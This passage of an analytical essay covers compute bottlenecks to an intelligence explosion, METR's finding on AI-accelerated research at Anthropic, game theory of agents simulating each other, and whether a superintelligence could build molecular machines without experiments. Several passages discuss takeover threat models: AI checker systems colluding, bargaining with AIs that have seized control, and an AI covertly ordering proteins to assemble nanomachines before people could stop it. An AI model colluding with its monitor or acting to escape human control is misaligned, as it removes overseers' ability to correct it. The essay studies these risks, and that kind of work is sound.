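| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10.4 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 17.6 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 31.6 | no limit |

Epoch pointed to an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which would cap progress at about six times its present speed. Progress could then slow again as the easy ideas ran out.

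The maximum speed also depends on the weights. With ρ = −0.2, it would fall from 32 to 7.6 if computing had a weight of two thirds instead of a half. So an uncertain guess about how much computing matters today can change the maximum as much as the exponent does.

### Reasons to doubt the cap

Forethought argues that factory data are a poor guide. The studies behind them typically cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, but automated research would bring smarter and faster ones. Estimates over longer periods show weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because firms reorganize to use whatever they have in abundance, which AI researchers who think very fast might do in days.

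Researchers can also get more out of the same chips by thinking more. They can design better experiments, stop failing ones early, and test ideas on smaller models. Wang and colleagues' results give this some support, since spending a few dollars on predictions replaced most of the experiments in each group of 16. But the best predictions needed hundreds of earlier experiments, and extra reasoning added very little without them.

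Forethought's most important argument may be that the scarce input is experiments, not chips. If better algorithms let researchers train an equally good model with half the computing power, they can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. Both inputs to the formula then grow, and doubling both doubles the speed whatever the value of ρ.

The usual reply is that only experiments close in size to the largest models are informative enough. When algorithms improve, laboratories use them to build better large models, so an experiment, say, a hundredth the size of the largest training run still uses as many chips as before. Forethought answers that over the past decade the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of computing power. The number of such experiments the world could run must therefore have fallen, yet progress didn't slow down.

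Readers disputed this in the comments on the forum version of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. One pointed out that a company that raises its spending on a model from $1 million to $100 million can still spend another $50 million on 500 experiments, each a thousandth of the model's size. The history would then be consistent with large experiments being essential. The essay's author thought laboratories had expanded their largest runs faster than their total computing, but wasn't confident.

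Another reader objected to the formula, arguing that computing for AI experiments had grown about a hundred-million-fold in 13 years, and research labour perhaps a thousand- to ten-thousand-fold. If the two were hard to substitute for each other, one of them should have become nearly worthless by now, but companies still pay heavily for both. The author accepted this as a strong objection to the simple formula, but it is weaker against the version that counts large experiments, because their number hasn't grown in the same way.

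The same reader imagined a company that had OpenAI's computers but whose staff thought ten times more slowly and whose best researchers were only as good as OpenAI's typical one. The reader argued that this company would probably make progress about ten times more slowly, and that it would be a strange coincidence if better researchers made a large difference up to the present human level and hardly any beyond it. The author replied that today's researchers keep asking for more computing, which shows that experiments are already scarce, and that the slower staff might not be able to use the computers they had. I also find the coincidence hard to accept, but it is stronger evidence against a low cap than against there being a cap.

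Forethought concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, so the cap would matter only in the later stages of an explosion. It estimates a 10–40% chance of an explosion, which it defines as software improvements alone being worth, within a year, at least a 100,000-fold increase in the computing used for training.

### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers in AI research itself. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Computing had become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If computing can easily substitute for researchers, companies should have responded by using much more computing per employee.

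The first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between computing and labor is 2.58, which means that when wages double relative to the price of computing, a company uses about six times as much computing per employee. At that elasticity, thinking can readily replace computing, so a fixed supply of computing does not cap progress.

The second estimate replaces computing with the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models. Those models grew so much that each experiment became more expensive, even though computing became cheaper. Companies paid the higher price anyway, which suggests that they had no good substitute. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

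So the same companies' behaviour implies either no cap or no speed-up, depending on which input is treated as scarce. The data aren't enough to tell which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. They also had to piece together many of the wages from job advertisements and similar sources.

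In Whitfill and Wu's model, an elasticity below 1 rules out a software intelligence explosion unless each improvement makes the next one easier to find. In that case, human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. Their model keeps research computing fixed, so it leaves out Forethought's point that better algorithms reduce the computing each experiment needs.

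Results from small experiments may not hold for large models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured improvement in algorithms may come from a handful of innovations that help more as models get larger. Small experiments could easily miss these, which would make computing power a tighter bottleneck. But the same analysis finds that earlier studies may have underestimated software progress, and correcting that makes an explosion look more likely. When Wang and colleagues ran experiments that trained language models from scratch, the models had fewer than 200 million parameters (adjustable numbers), so the results can't show how well a research world model would predict outcomes for the largest models.

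### The acceleration at Anthropic

The best evidence on actual speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It spent about 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI use, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

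The speed-up was 1.9 times on a combined index of benchmark scores, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the finding may hold only for well-specified tasks that a program can grade.

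This is strong evidence against the extreme view that extra thinking adds nothing without extra experiments. It is much weaker evidence of where the cap is, because almost every cap in the table above allows a speed of 2. Even with computing held fixed, doubling the speed takes 4 times as much thinking if ρ is 0 and 5.2 times as much if ρ is −0.4. To tell these values of ρ apart, METR would have to know quite precisely how much research thinking AI had added.

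Nobody knows how much thinking has increased. In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive. If thinking had increased 12-fold while progress only doubled, the formula would give a ρ of about −0.8 and a cap of only 2.4. But METR considers the polls very weak evidence, and a worker's productivity on one task isn't the same as the company's. Thomas Kwa points out that if half of a researcher's time goes on work other than programming that can't be sped up, even instant programming can at most double their output.

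Anthropic's computing power didn't stay fixed during the period. METR ruled out an acceleration in the growth of computing power used for training, but that doesn't show that progress would have doubled on the same chips. The finding therefore can't show what would happen if AI systems multiplied while the supply of chips stayed fixed.

METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, computing and data, and saw no evidence of any that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in that conclusion, which changed several times during the investigation. Outsiders can't check it, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown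 Calls* (2026). He said revealing exactly what drives the acceleration could show other companies how to go faster.

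## Simulating another decision-maker instead of dealing with it

Unlike the weather, a fusion capsule or a training run, a person or program that makes decisions may behave differently because someone can simulate it. For example, a borrower who knows that the lender can predict a default has a reason to become someone who repays. Good's theorem requires that making an observation not change the situation. When that condition fails, as it does here, even free information can leave an agent worse off.

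The problem is more practical with AI agents than with people, because a developer can share a program's code or let someone else run a copy of it.

### A trust game with a price on simulation

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which one player can learn, at a fixed cost, what the other will do. It examines whether this would help the two cooperate, and when a player would do it in a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

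Their main example is a trust game. Here is a version with simpler numbers, in which each cell gives Alice's payoff and then Bob's.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob betrays |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts Bob | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Alice walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice trusts Bob, he earns more by betraying her. Alice can see this, so she walks away and both get 0, although both would prefer 1 each.

Now suppose Bob acts through a program, and Alice can run a copy to see what it will do. Running the copy reduces her payoff by c, which is less than ½. If the copy cooperates, she trusts Bob, and if it betrays her, she walks away. If Alice always simulated, Bob would always cooperate. But then Alice could avoid losing c by trusting him without simulating, and Bob would go back to betraying her. So in the cooperative equilibrium, both players must act partly at random.

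Let q be the probability that Bob betrays. Alice is willing to mix blind trust and simulation only if they pay the same on average:

blind trust: (1 − q) × 1 + q × (−1) = 1 − 2q

simulation: (1 − q) × 1 + q × 0 − c = 1 − q − c

These are equal when q = c. Let s be the probability that Alice simulates, and suppose that she otherwise trusts blindly. Bob is willing to mix only if his two actions pay the same:

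cooperation: 1

betrayal: s × 0 + (1 − s) × 2 = 2(1 − s)

These are equal when s = ½. So Bob betrays with probability c, and Alice simulates half the time. Alice averages 1 − 2c and Bob averages 1, so both do better than without simulation. If c is 0.02, Bob betrays in about 2 games out of 100, and Alice catches him in one of them.

When simulating Bob takes fewer resources, he betrays Alice less often, but she still simulates him half the time. She has to simulate just often enough to remove his temptation to betray her, and that depends on his payoffs. If his payoff from betrayal were 10 instead of 2, she would have to simulate him 90% of the time.

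Simulating Bob saves Alice 1 whenever he would have betrayed her, which happens with probability q, so the value of information is q. In equilibrium this equals the cost of simulating, so on average she does no better by simulating than by trusting him blindly. Both players gain only because the chance of a simulation makes Bob betray her less often. Kovařík and colleagues prove that the value of information equals the cost in every equilibrium where the first player simulates sometimes but not always.

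The bad equilibrium still exists. If Bob is certain to betray, Alice already knows what a simulation would show, so she walks away without simulating. Simulation therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If c is above ½, the bad equilibrium is the only one, because simulation is never worth more than ½ to Alice, whatever q is.

### When simulation helps and when it hurts

The most encouraging theorem in the 2023 paper covers games where a lack of trust in the second player is the only obstacle to cooperation. In these games, both players would do better than in any existing equilibrium if the second player could publicly commit to one action. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if simulation is cheap enough, such a game has a new equilibrium that is better for both players than any they had before. (The theorem also needs a technical condition about ties between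 the first player's best replies.)

Other theorems show that as the cost of simulation changes, the simulating player's strategy stays the same and the other player's changes linearly, as in the trust game, except at a finite number of costs where the equilibrium can jump. The simulating player always simulates if someone pays them to, and the other player then in effect moves first. If simulation costs too much, the players play the original game.

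When simulation takes few resources, it also makes most games easier to solve. If the payoffs contain no coincidental ties, a computer can find every equilibrium in time proportional to the size of the payoff table. But for games in general, it is co-NP-hard to tell whether simulation adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players as all the old ones, so there is probably no method that does this quickly for every game.

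Simulation doesn't always help. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, it can only help the player who simulates. It can also hurt that player, even when it is free and voluntary, as in this game:

| | Bob plays left | Bob plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Alice plays down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Bob does better by playing left whatever Alice does, so she plays down and gets 2. Now suppose Bob expects Alice to simulate him and see his move before she chooses. If he plays left, she will play down and he will get 1, but if he plays right, she will play up and he will get 2. So he plays right, and Alice gets only 1. When simulation is free, this outcome is a second equilibrium, and if someone paid Alice to simulate, it would be the only one.

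Simulation can also hurt both players. In another of their examples, Alice proposes a joint business that would earn each of them 100. Bob would keep his share in an account protected by a four-letter password. Without simulation, Alice wouldn't try to guess it, because a wrong guess would send her to jail. If she could simulate Bob at little cost, she could see which password he picks and take the money. Bob expects this and turns down the business, so neither of them earns the 100.

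### A program that acts at random

In the 2023 paper, a simulation reveals the other player's actual move, including the result of any random choice. But a program can take its random numbers from an unpredictable source, in which case a simulation reveals only the probabilities of its moves. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues show in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) that this can destroy the benefit of simulating.

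In the trust game above, suppose Bob submits a program that cooperates with probability p. If Alice simulates it and learns p, trusting it will earn her 2p − 1 on average, so she trusts it if p is at least ½. The cost of simulating, c, doesn't affect this choice because she has already paid it. Bob therefore has no reason to submit a program that cooperates more than half the time. But at p = ½, trusting earns Alice 0 on average, so simulating leaves her with a loss of c. She can foresee this, so she doesn't simulate, and both players again get 0. More generally, this kind of simulation provably can't create an equilibrium that is better for both players if the simulated player sees the other's move before choosing its own.

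Giving Alice the option to trust Bob only partly can help. In one example, full trust earns Alice $20,000 if Bob's program cooperates and loses her $100,000 if it doesn't, while partial trust earns her $10,000 or loses her $25,000. Full trust is now her best choice only if the program cooperates at least 88% of the time, and at 88% it earns her about $5,900 on average. Bob wants her full trust, so he usually submits a program that cooperates just often enough to earn it, but he sometimes submits one that always betrays. If a simulation costs $2,000, the payoffs imply that he submits the always-betraying program 8% of the time. Alice sometimes simulates and sometimes gives partial trust without simulating, and she averages about $3,400 after paying for simulations.

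Hiding the actual move can also help. If Bob's program picks the password at random, Alice can't learn it by running a copy, and the joint business becomes possible again. Kovařík and colleagues use this to construct a game where learning the probabilities, but not the actual move, helps both players.

### Programs that simulate each other

If both players can simulate each other, the simulations may never end. Suppose each player submits a program that can read and run the other player's program. They play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 2. Both get 1 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does, but each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. A natural program would simulate its opponent and copy its move. But if both players submit this program, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on forever.

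*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a solution that Oesterheld published in 2019. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without simulating its opponent. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and copies the move. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations has a chance ε of ending at each step, so with ε = 0.05 it contains 19 simulations on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and all the others copy it.

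An opponent gains by cooperating with this program. If the opponent cooperates with probability q, the program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, so the opponent's average payoff is

2 × [ε + (1 − ε)q] − q = 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q

As long as ε is below ½, this increases with q, and the opponent does best by always cooperating.

With three players, the method fails because each program has to simulate two others, so the simulations multiply. If ε is 0.05, each program starts an average of 1.9 more, which makes over 600 at the tenth level. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many more levels they run. The programs can then sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the others could limit that player to. Without the shared sequence, programs that rely on simulation can't reach all of these outcomes.

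*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) proposes another approach, in which the players watch a simulation of their game together. A single simulation is useless in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because players who have watched one know they aren't in it and can safely betray each other. The simulated players therefore watch a simulation too, and so on, with perhaps a 1% chance at each level that the simulating device refuses to go further. A player who has watched several levels can't tell whether they are being simulated themselves.

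Suppose both players cooperate unless they have seen a betrayal at a lower level. If the device runs each further level with probability p, a player's chance of being the real one is 1 − p. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a real player gains 1 by betraying. A simulated player who betrays causes the real players to betray each other, which lowers the player's payoff by 1, since only the real outcome counts. Betraying therefore lowers a player's expected payoff if p is above ½, and at p = 0.99 the expected loss is 0.98.

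Kovarik and colleagues prove that this arrangement is equivalent to playing the game repeatedly without a known last round, so it also allows the unfair equilibria of repeated games, in which one player extorts the other. If the number of levels has a fixed limit, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma unravels, as it does in a repeated game with a known last round.

All of these schemes require that the simulated agent can't tell it is in a simulation. This is easy to arrange if Alice and Bob each give a trusted third party a small program that reads a list of numbers and prints how much to donate to a charity. If the programs had to donate through real online bank accounts, the third party would have to build convincing copies of the banks' systems. The simulated program also has to be the one that acts later, but an opponent could supply fake code or change its program after the simulation.

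A program can also try to prove what its opponent will do instead of running it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses a program that cooperates only if it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate. If the maximum length is large enough, two of these programs each find a proof and cooperate, though one might expect them to wait for each other and both betray.

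Cooper and colleagues prefer simulation because it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, while running one is easy. A 2013 tournament supports their preference. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), the programs in it could read each other's code, but analysing it was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. The organizers of a later contest gave programs a built-in way to simulate their opponents. In early 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) still described the benefits of simulation as mostly theoretical and noted that nobody had studied them with strategic agents in the real world.

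Outsiders may not want the agents to cooperate. For example, developers sometimes use one AI system to check another, and the two could collude. Duclaux and colleagues found that programs in simulated Prisoner's Dilemmas cooperated more when they knew more about each other, and suggest that developers of such checks may need to control how much the systems can learn about each other.

### Agents that can never meet

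Some writers ask whether agents could cooperate without ever interacting, for example two civilisations too far apart for any signal to pass between them. Such agents can't observe or experiment on each other, so simulation is one of their few sources of information. In *acausal trade*, each agent does something the other values because it predicts that the other will do the same in return. Each has only its prediction to rely on, because neither can ever check whether the other kept its side of the deal.

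In *acausal normalcy*, Andrew Critch imagines one civilisation that cares about animals and another that likes beautiful paperclips. They reach an agreement in which the first makes some paperclips and the second gives some animals happy lives. In the usual story of how they agree, each civilisation simulates the other, including the other's simulation of it, and so on. Critch argues that this is inefficient, because each side could instead write out an argument or proof about the other without an infinite regress.

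One of Critch's examples is a result called Payor's lemma. Let x be the statement that both sides keep the agreement, and write □x for "x is provable". Suppose each side follows the rule of keeping the agreement if it is provable that □x implies x, in other words that a proof of the agreement would be enough to make it hold. Then:

1. If x is true, then "□x implies x" is true as well, by ordinary logic.
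2. So anyone who has a proof of x can turn it into a proof of "□x implies x".
3. By the rule, a proof of "□x implies x" makes both sides keep the agreement. Combined with step 2, this shows that □x implies x.
4. Steps 1 to 3 are themselves a proof of "□x implies x", so by the rule both sides keep the agreement.

The proof takes a few lines, while a nested simulation might have to run a whole civilisation many times. But the proof assumes that both sides follow the rule. A civilisation can't use it to learn whether a distant one follows that rule, or what the distant one wants. An agent's own values are weak evidence about this, since they are "one sample among countless samples", as one commenter on the essay put it.

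Critch answers that civilisations should look for norms that almost any civilisation would accept, such as asking for consent before crossing someone else's boundary, instead of bargaining with particular partners. Working out such norms requires knowing much less about each partner. Other readers weren't convinced. One asked why civilisations wouldn't merge their values instead, and pointed out that many civilisations might be AI systems whose makers had lost control of them, which would make their preferences even harder to guess.

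Another reader replied that some simulations may still be worth running. Each method probably has diminishing returns, so an agent that learns most of what it needs from argument could still benefit from a few simulations. The agent could also avoid nesting by assuming a result for each inner simulation instead of running it. This reply seems right, because Critch's objection is strongest against endless nesting, and Oesterheld's program shows that even nested simulations can be made to stop.

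It is also unclear whether acausal trade makes sense. In a 2026 discussion, *If we’re in a sim, it’s being used for acausal trade*, one participant argued that nobody can be sure it does without a satisfactory theory of rational choice. Another replied that trade based on simulation works even for agents that care only about the effects of their actions, because an agent that might be in a simulation can affect the people running it. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* describes such a deal. If humans keep control of AI, they simulate AI systems that have taken over, and give planets to those that spare humanity. An AI that really has taken over then has a reason to spare the Earth, because it can't rule out being in one of these simulations. Humans get this protection by giving up planets in the worlds where they keep control.

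Another problem raised in the 2026 discussion is that there may be far too many civilisations to simulate them all, so each could only simulate a sample and decide how generous to be based on the average behaviour in it. This gives each civilisation a reason to free-ride. If one civilisation out of a billion stops giving, the average hardly changes, so it still receives almost as much as before. If enough of them reason this way, the trade collapses.

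The reply was that the number of civilisations doesn't matter if each one rewards individuals instead of responding to the average. If every civilisation simulates a million others, then on average a million others simulate each civilisation, however many there are. A free-rider would lose the rewards from all of them. But to see whether a simulated civilisation is generous to those it simulates, the simulation has to include at least some of the nesting that Critch wanted to avoid. Each civilisation could also avoid the computation by giving rewards without simulating the others, just as Alice is tempted to trust Bob without looking. In the trust game, the two players' temptations balance at a low rate of betrayal. The participant who proposed individual rewards thought they would be stable once established, but left open whether civilisations that can't communicate could establish them.

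## Could a superintelligence skip experiments?

Civilisations that can never meet can't experiment on each other, but an AI system on Earth could run experiments. These take time, money and laboratories, and people might notice them. A *superintelligence* is a hypothetical AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking. Some writers expect that a superintelligence could design a new physical technology, such as molecule-sized machines, and get it to work with few or no trials. If they are right, the technology could arrive within weeks and with little warning, whereas years of laboratory work would give people time to see what the AI is doing and perhaps stop it.

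### How much the data already contain

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, made the best-known case that a superintelligence would need little data in a 2008 short story, *That Alien Message*. In a world where the average IQ is 140, one star begins to brighten or dim each second, giving one bit of information. The changes stop after 4,194,304 bits, or about seven weeks. Scientists find that the bits form a grid, and they have ten years to study it before the next grid arrives. After several grids, they work out that the grids are frames of a video from a world with different physics.

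The beings who sent the video are slow and not very bright. Humanity eventually reads their physics papers, breaks into their computers, and tricks one of the beings into mixing chemicals that assemble into tiny machines. This takes three days for the senders and half a billion years for the humans. The humans represent an AI that thinks much faster than its makers.

Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* argues that even Einstein learned only a tiny fraction of what the available observations could have taught him. It says a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. But even in the story, the humans use the results of the aliens' experiments, and the first machines the humans make serve mainly to build better ones.

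Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from data. There are 2ⁿ possible sequences of results from n yes-or-no observations, so they can separate at most 2ⁿ hypotheses that each predict a definite sequence. With more hypotheses than that, at least two would predict the same sequence. Twenty observations can separate about a million hypotheses, and separating a billion takes at least 30.

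On average, a yes-or-no observation can rule out at most half of the remaining probability, though a lucky one can rule out nearly all of it. Suppose hypotheses with a total probability of p predict "yes" and the rest predict "no". A "yes" has probability p and rules out 1 − p, while a "no" has probability 1 − p and rules out p. The average amount ruled out is therefore 2p(1 − p), which is at most ½.

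This limit is very loose. An uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, contains about 7.4 million bits. A program that simulates general relativity in 500 lines of 40 characters would take up only 160,000 bits. Counting bits therefore can't refute Yudkowsky's claim about the apple. But a bit helps to choose between two theories only if they give it different probabilities, and almost every bit in a video of an apple would be the same under Newton's theory of gravity as under Einstein's.

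### What three frames of an apple leave open

A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the apple example in detail. A superintelligence would learn a great deal from the first few frames, including that objects exist in three dimensions and can accelerate. The returns then diminish quickly, and frame 2,001 would add almost nothing to the first 2,000.

The video also doesn't show what makes the apple fall. In Newton's theory all masses attract each other, so two apples should too. If each has a mass of 0.1 kg and they are half a metre apart, the force between them in newtons is

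F = G × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹²

where G is the gravitational constant. In ten seconds this force would move each apple about a millionth of a millimetre. (The figure that titotal gives is a tenth of this, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times as hard.

On the video, two apples of different mass fall at the same rate and don't approach each other. To an observer who has never heard of the Earth, this looks like evidence against attraction between masses. The ground might pull on everything equally, or the camera might be inside an accelerating spaceship. To measure the attraction in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed heavy balls, a delicately suspended rod and an enclosure to keep out draughts. The difference between Newton's theory and Einstein's is even harder to detect. Astronomers found it in the orbit of Mercury,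 which shifts by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts.

The pictures of an apple and some grass that titotal gives the reader as evidence are computer graphics, made with programs that include neither theory. So nobody could correctly deduce from them that general relativity governs the world they show.

Yudkowsky claimed only that relativity would be under consideration, perhaps ranked below Newton's theory. A mind with enormous computing power could well list relativity among many possible theories, since mathematicians had invented the geometry it uses before Einstein needed it. But an agent that has to act, for example by setting the clocks on a navigation satellite, would need to know which theory was right.

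A real AI system would also have far more than three frames, as titotal agrees. It could look up relativity and the measurements of Mercury online. The main obstacle to a new technology is therefore learning the many particular facts about how new materials and parts behave, rather than the known laws of physics. Existing data may or may not determine those facts.

### Making tests fewer and faster

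Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who together wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), accept that a superintelligence would sometimes have to wait for a test. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to the book, they compare its position to a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback. If a car makes the travel ten times as fast, it takes 0.2 hours, and the hour in the shop stays the same:

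speed-up = 3 / (0.2 + 1) = 2.5

If a third of a trip is spent waiting, even instant travel would make the trip only 3 times as fast. Likewise, if a research project is two thirds thinking and one third waiting for tests, an AI that thinks 10,000 times as fast as people would finish it just under 3 times as fast.

This assumes that the tests stay the same. Yudkowsky and Soares list six ways in which more or better thinking could reduce the need for them or speed them up:

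- realise that earlier observations already contain the answer
- find a faster test that is about as reliable
- run many quick, less reliable tests in parallel
- test many things in one complicated experiment and untangle the results afterwards
- build something that experiments faster, such as a single bacterium that makes all the drugs the AI wants to try
- take the ten best guesses and build a device that works whichever of them is true

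If methods like these cut the hour in the shop to six minutes, the trip would take 18 minutes and be 10 times as fast as before.

Engineers already do some of this when tests are expensive. Programmers can release software, see what breaks and fix it, but space probe designers can't, so they spend much longer getting the probe right and fit it with general-purpose instruments that scientists can later use for experiments nobody had thought of at launch. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention early GPS satellites, whose makers allowed for clocks with or without Einstein's correction and so didn't have to settle before launch whether it was needed.

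Most items on the list still involve tests. Running many tests in parallel won't remove an error they all share. Building a device that works for every possibility avoids testing, but it becomes difficult with several unknowns. If three questions each have ten possible answers, the device has to handle 1,000 combinations.

To show how much an existing record can contain, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that general relativity explained Mercury's orbit before astronomers tested it on starlight during the 1919 eclipse. They argue that careful thinkers could have accepted the theory without waiting for the eclipse. That may be true, but Einstein still needed measurements. He used old ones extremely well, and Mercury's orbit was evidence only because astronomers had measured it very precisely for a long time.

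### Calculating the result of a test

An AI could also try to calculate what a test would show. Physicists know the quantum mechanical equations that describe how electrons hold atoms together, but solving them exactly takes too much computing for all but very small systems. If a program represents space as a grid with ten points in each direction, describing one electron takes 10³ numbers, one for each point. Because electrons affect one another, describing two takes a number for every pair of positions, or 10⁶, and describing N takes 10³ᴺ. A sodium atom and a chlorine atom, the ingredients of table salt, have 28 electrons between them, so describing those electrons takes 10⁸⁴ numbers. Symmetry reduces the count considerably, but with every known exact method that works for molecules in general, the computing required on an ordinary computer grows exponentially with the size of the system.

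Chemists therefore use approximations. The most popular, density functional theory, works with the overall density of electrons instead of every combination of their positions. The computing it needs typically grows with the cube of the number of electrons, so a system ten times as large needs about 1,000 times as much. But the approximation can give inaccurate energies. At room temperature, an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole (a standard unit for molecular energies) in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted speed of the reaction about fivefold, and an error of 5 changes it more than 4,000-fold.

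A good approximation can still do far more than the exponential growth suggests. Nitrogenase, the enzyme that some microbes use to turn nitrogen into ammonia, contains the FeMo-cofactor, a cluster with seven iron atoms and one molybdenum atom. A widely studied model of the cluster has 113 electrons and 76 orbitals, each with room for two electrons. The electrons can be arranged in more than 10³⁵ ways, and many researchers have treated the model as a benchmark for future quantum computers. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, estimated its lowest energy on ordinary computers with an uncertainty of about 1 kilocalorie per mole, while one earlier attempt had an estimated error of about 63 kilocalories per mole.

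Zhai and colleagues realised that the important states of the model are mostly simple, and that the hard part is finding the best of a great many. They ran hundreds of relatively quick calculations to rank the candidates, then used slower, more accurate methods on the most promising ones. A clever programmer can therefore do far more than the number of possible arrangements would suggest, because a program doesn't have to examine them all.

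They also had to check the approximations, so they compared the answers from two methods with different weaknesses. Both answers relied on extrapolation, and the lowest energy that one of the methods reached directly was still almost 9 kilocalories per mole above the final estimate. Earlier studies using density functional theory had favoured one pattern of electron spins, but the better calculations found others with almost the same energy. The model also leaves out most of the enzyme, and nobody can measure the model's total energy. Chemists still need experiments to find out whether it includes what matters to how nitrogenase itself behaves.

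### Molecular machines on the first try

Living cells show that molecular machines are possible. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe kinesin, a protein that carries cargo along fibres inside nerve cells at up to 200 steps per second. Algae are in effect solar-powered factories that can copy themselves in less than a day. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to improve on these designs, because evolution can make only small changes, each of which must be useful on its own, and mostly builds with proteins, whose shapes depend on weak forces. Cells are weaker evidence that a superintelligence could do this without experiments, because they evolved through billions of years of trial and error.

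Yudkowsky has often described a scenario in which an AI emails DNA sequences to a company that turns them into proteins. Someone who doesn't know what the proteins are for mixes them together, and they assemble into a tiny factory that builds more advanced machines. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* argues that this would take extensive research in good laboratories. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time because other people have already studied every chip on it. New molecular machines would have no such well-understood parts. The AI couldn't simulate a whole machine from the basic laws of physics, and experiments on other subjects wouldn't reveal much about these parts.

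Theorists in molecular manufacturing used simulations to design a tool for placing pairs of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. In 2008, physicists at the University of Nottingham made an early attempt to put this kind of work into practice. After ten months they had only a few images of the diamond, too blurry to show whether an atom had landed in the right place. The theorists' calculations hadn't covered this imaging problem. The physicists switched to silicon and had more success. A superintelligence might have chosen silicon from the start, but only if existing microscopy papers contained enough information to show how difficult diamond would be to image.

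Small uncertainties also accumulate. Suppose a machine has 50 new parts, and the AI can be 95% sure that each will work. The chance that they all work is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If every part has an equally good backup that fails independently, the chance that at least one part in a given pair works is 99.75%, and the chance that the whole machine works is 0.9975⁵⁰, or about 88%.

So a design can succeed even when the AI is quite uncertain about its parts, much as a bridge can stand because its engineers made it stronger than their calculations required. But this assumes that the parts fail independently. If the AI has misjudged a force that acts on every part, the backups will fail too.

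In a comment on *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process*, Yudkowsky replies that the same style of argument would have led people in 2008 to say that even a superintelligence couldn't predict how proteins fold. Some told him so, and a much less capable program later did it. He adds that an AI wouldn't need to predict every protein's behaviour, only to find a few proteins that are unusually easy to predict. This is also a good answer to the exponential limit, since a designer can avoid materials that are hard to calculate. But it assumes that some predictable designs can do the job, which nobody has shown.

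Eric Drexler, who developed the idea of molecular manufacturing, notes in a passage quoted in the same discussion that nobody calculates the strength of a particular grade of steel from physical law. Engineers look it up, or pull a sample until it breaks, and then use the result to calculate how a bridge or car will behave. An AI could likewise measure a small set of molecular parts and calculate the rest. That would take far fewer experiments than building complete machines by trial and error, but it would still need a laboratory.

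### When nobody knows what to measure

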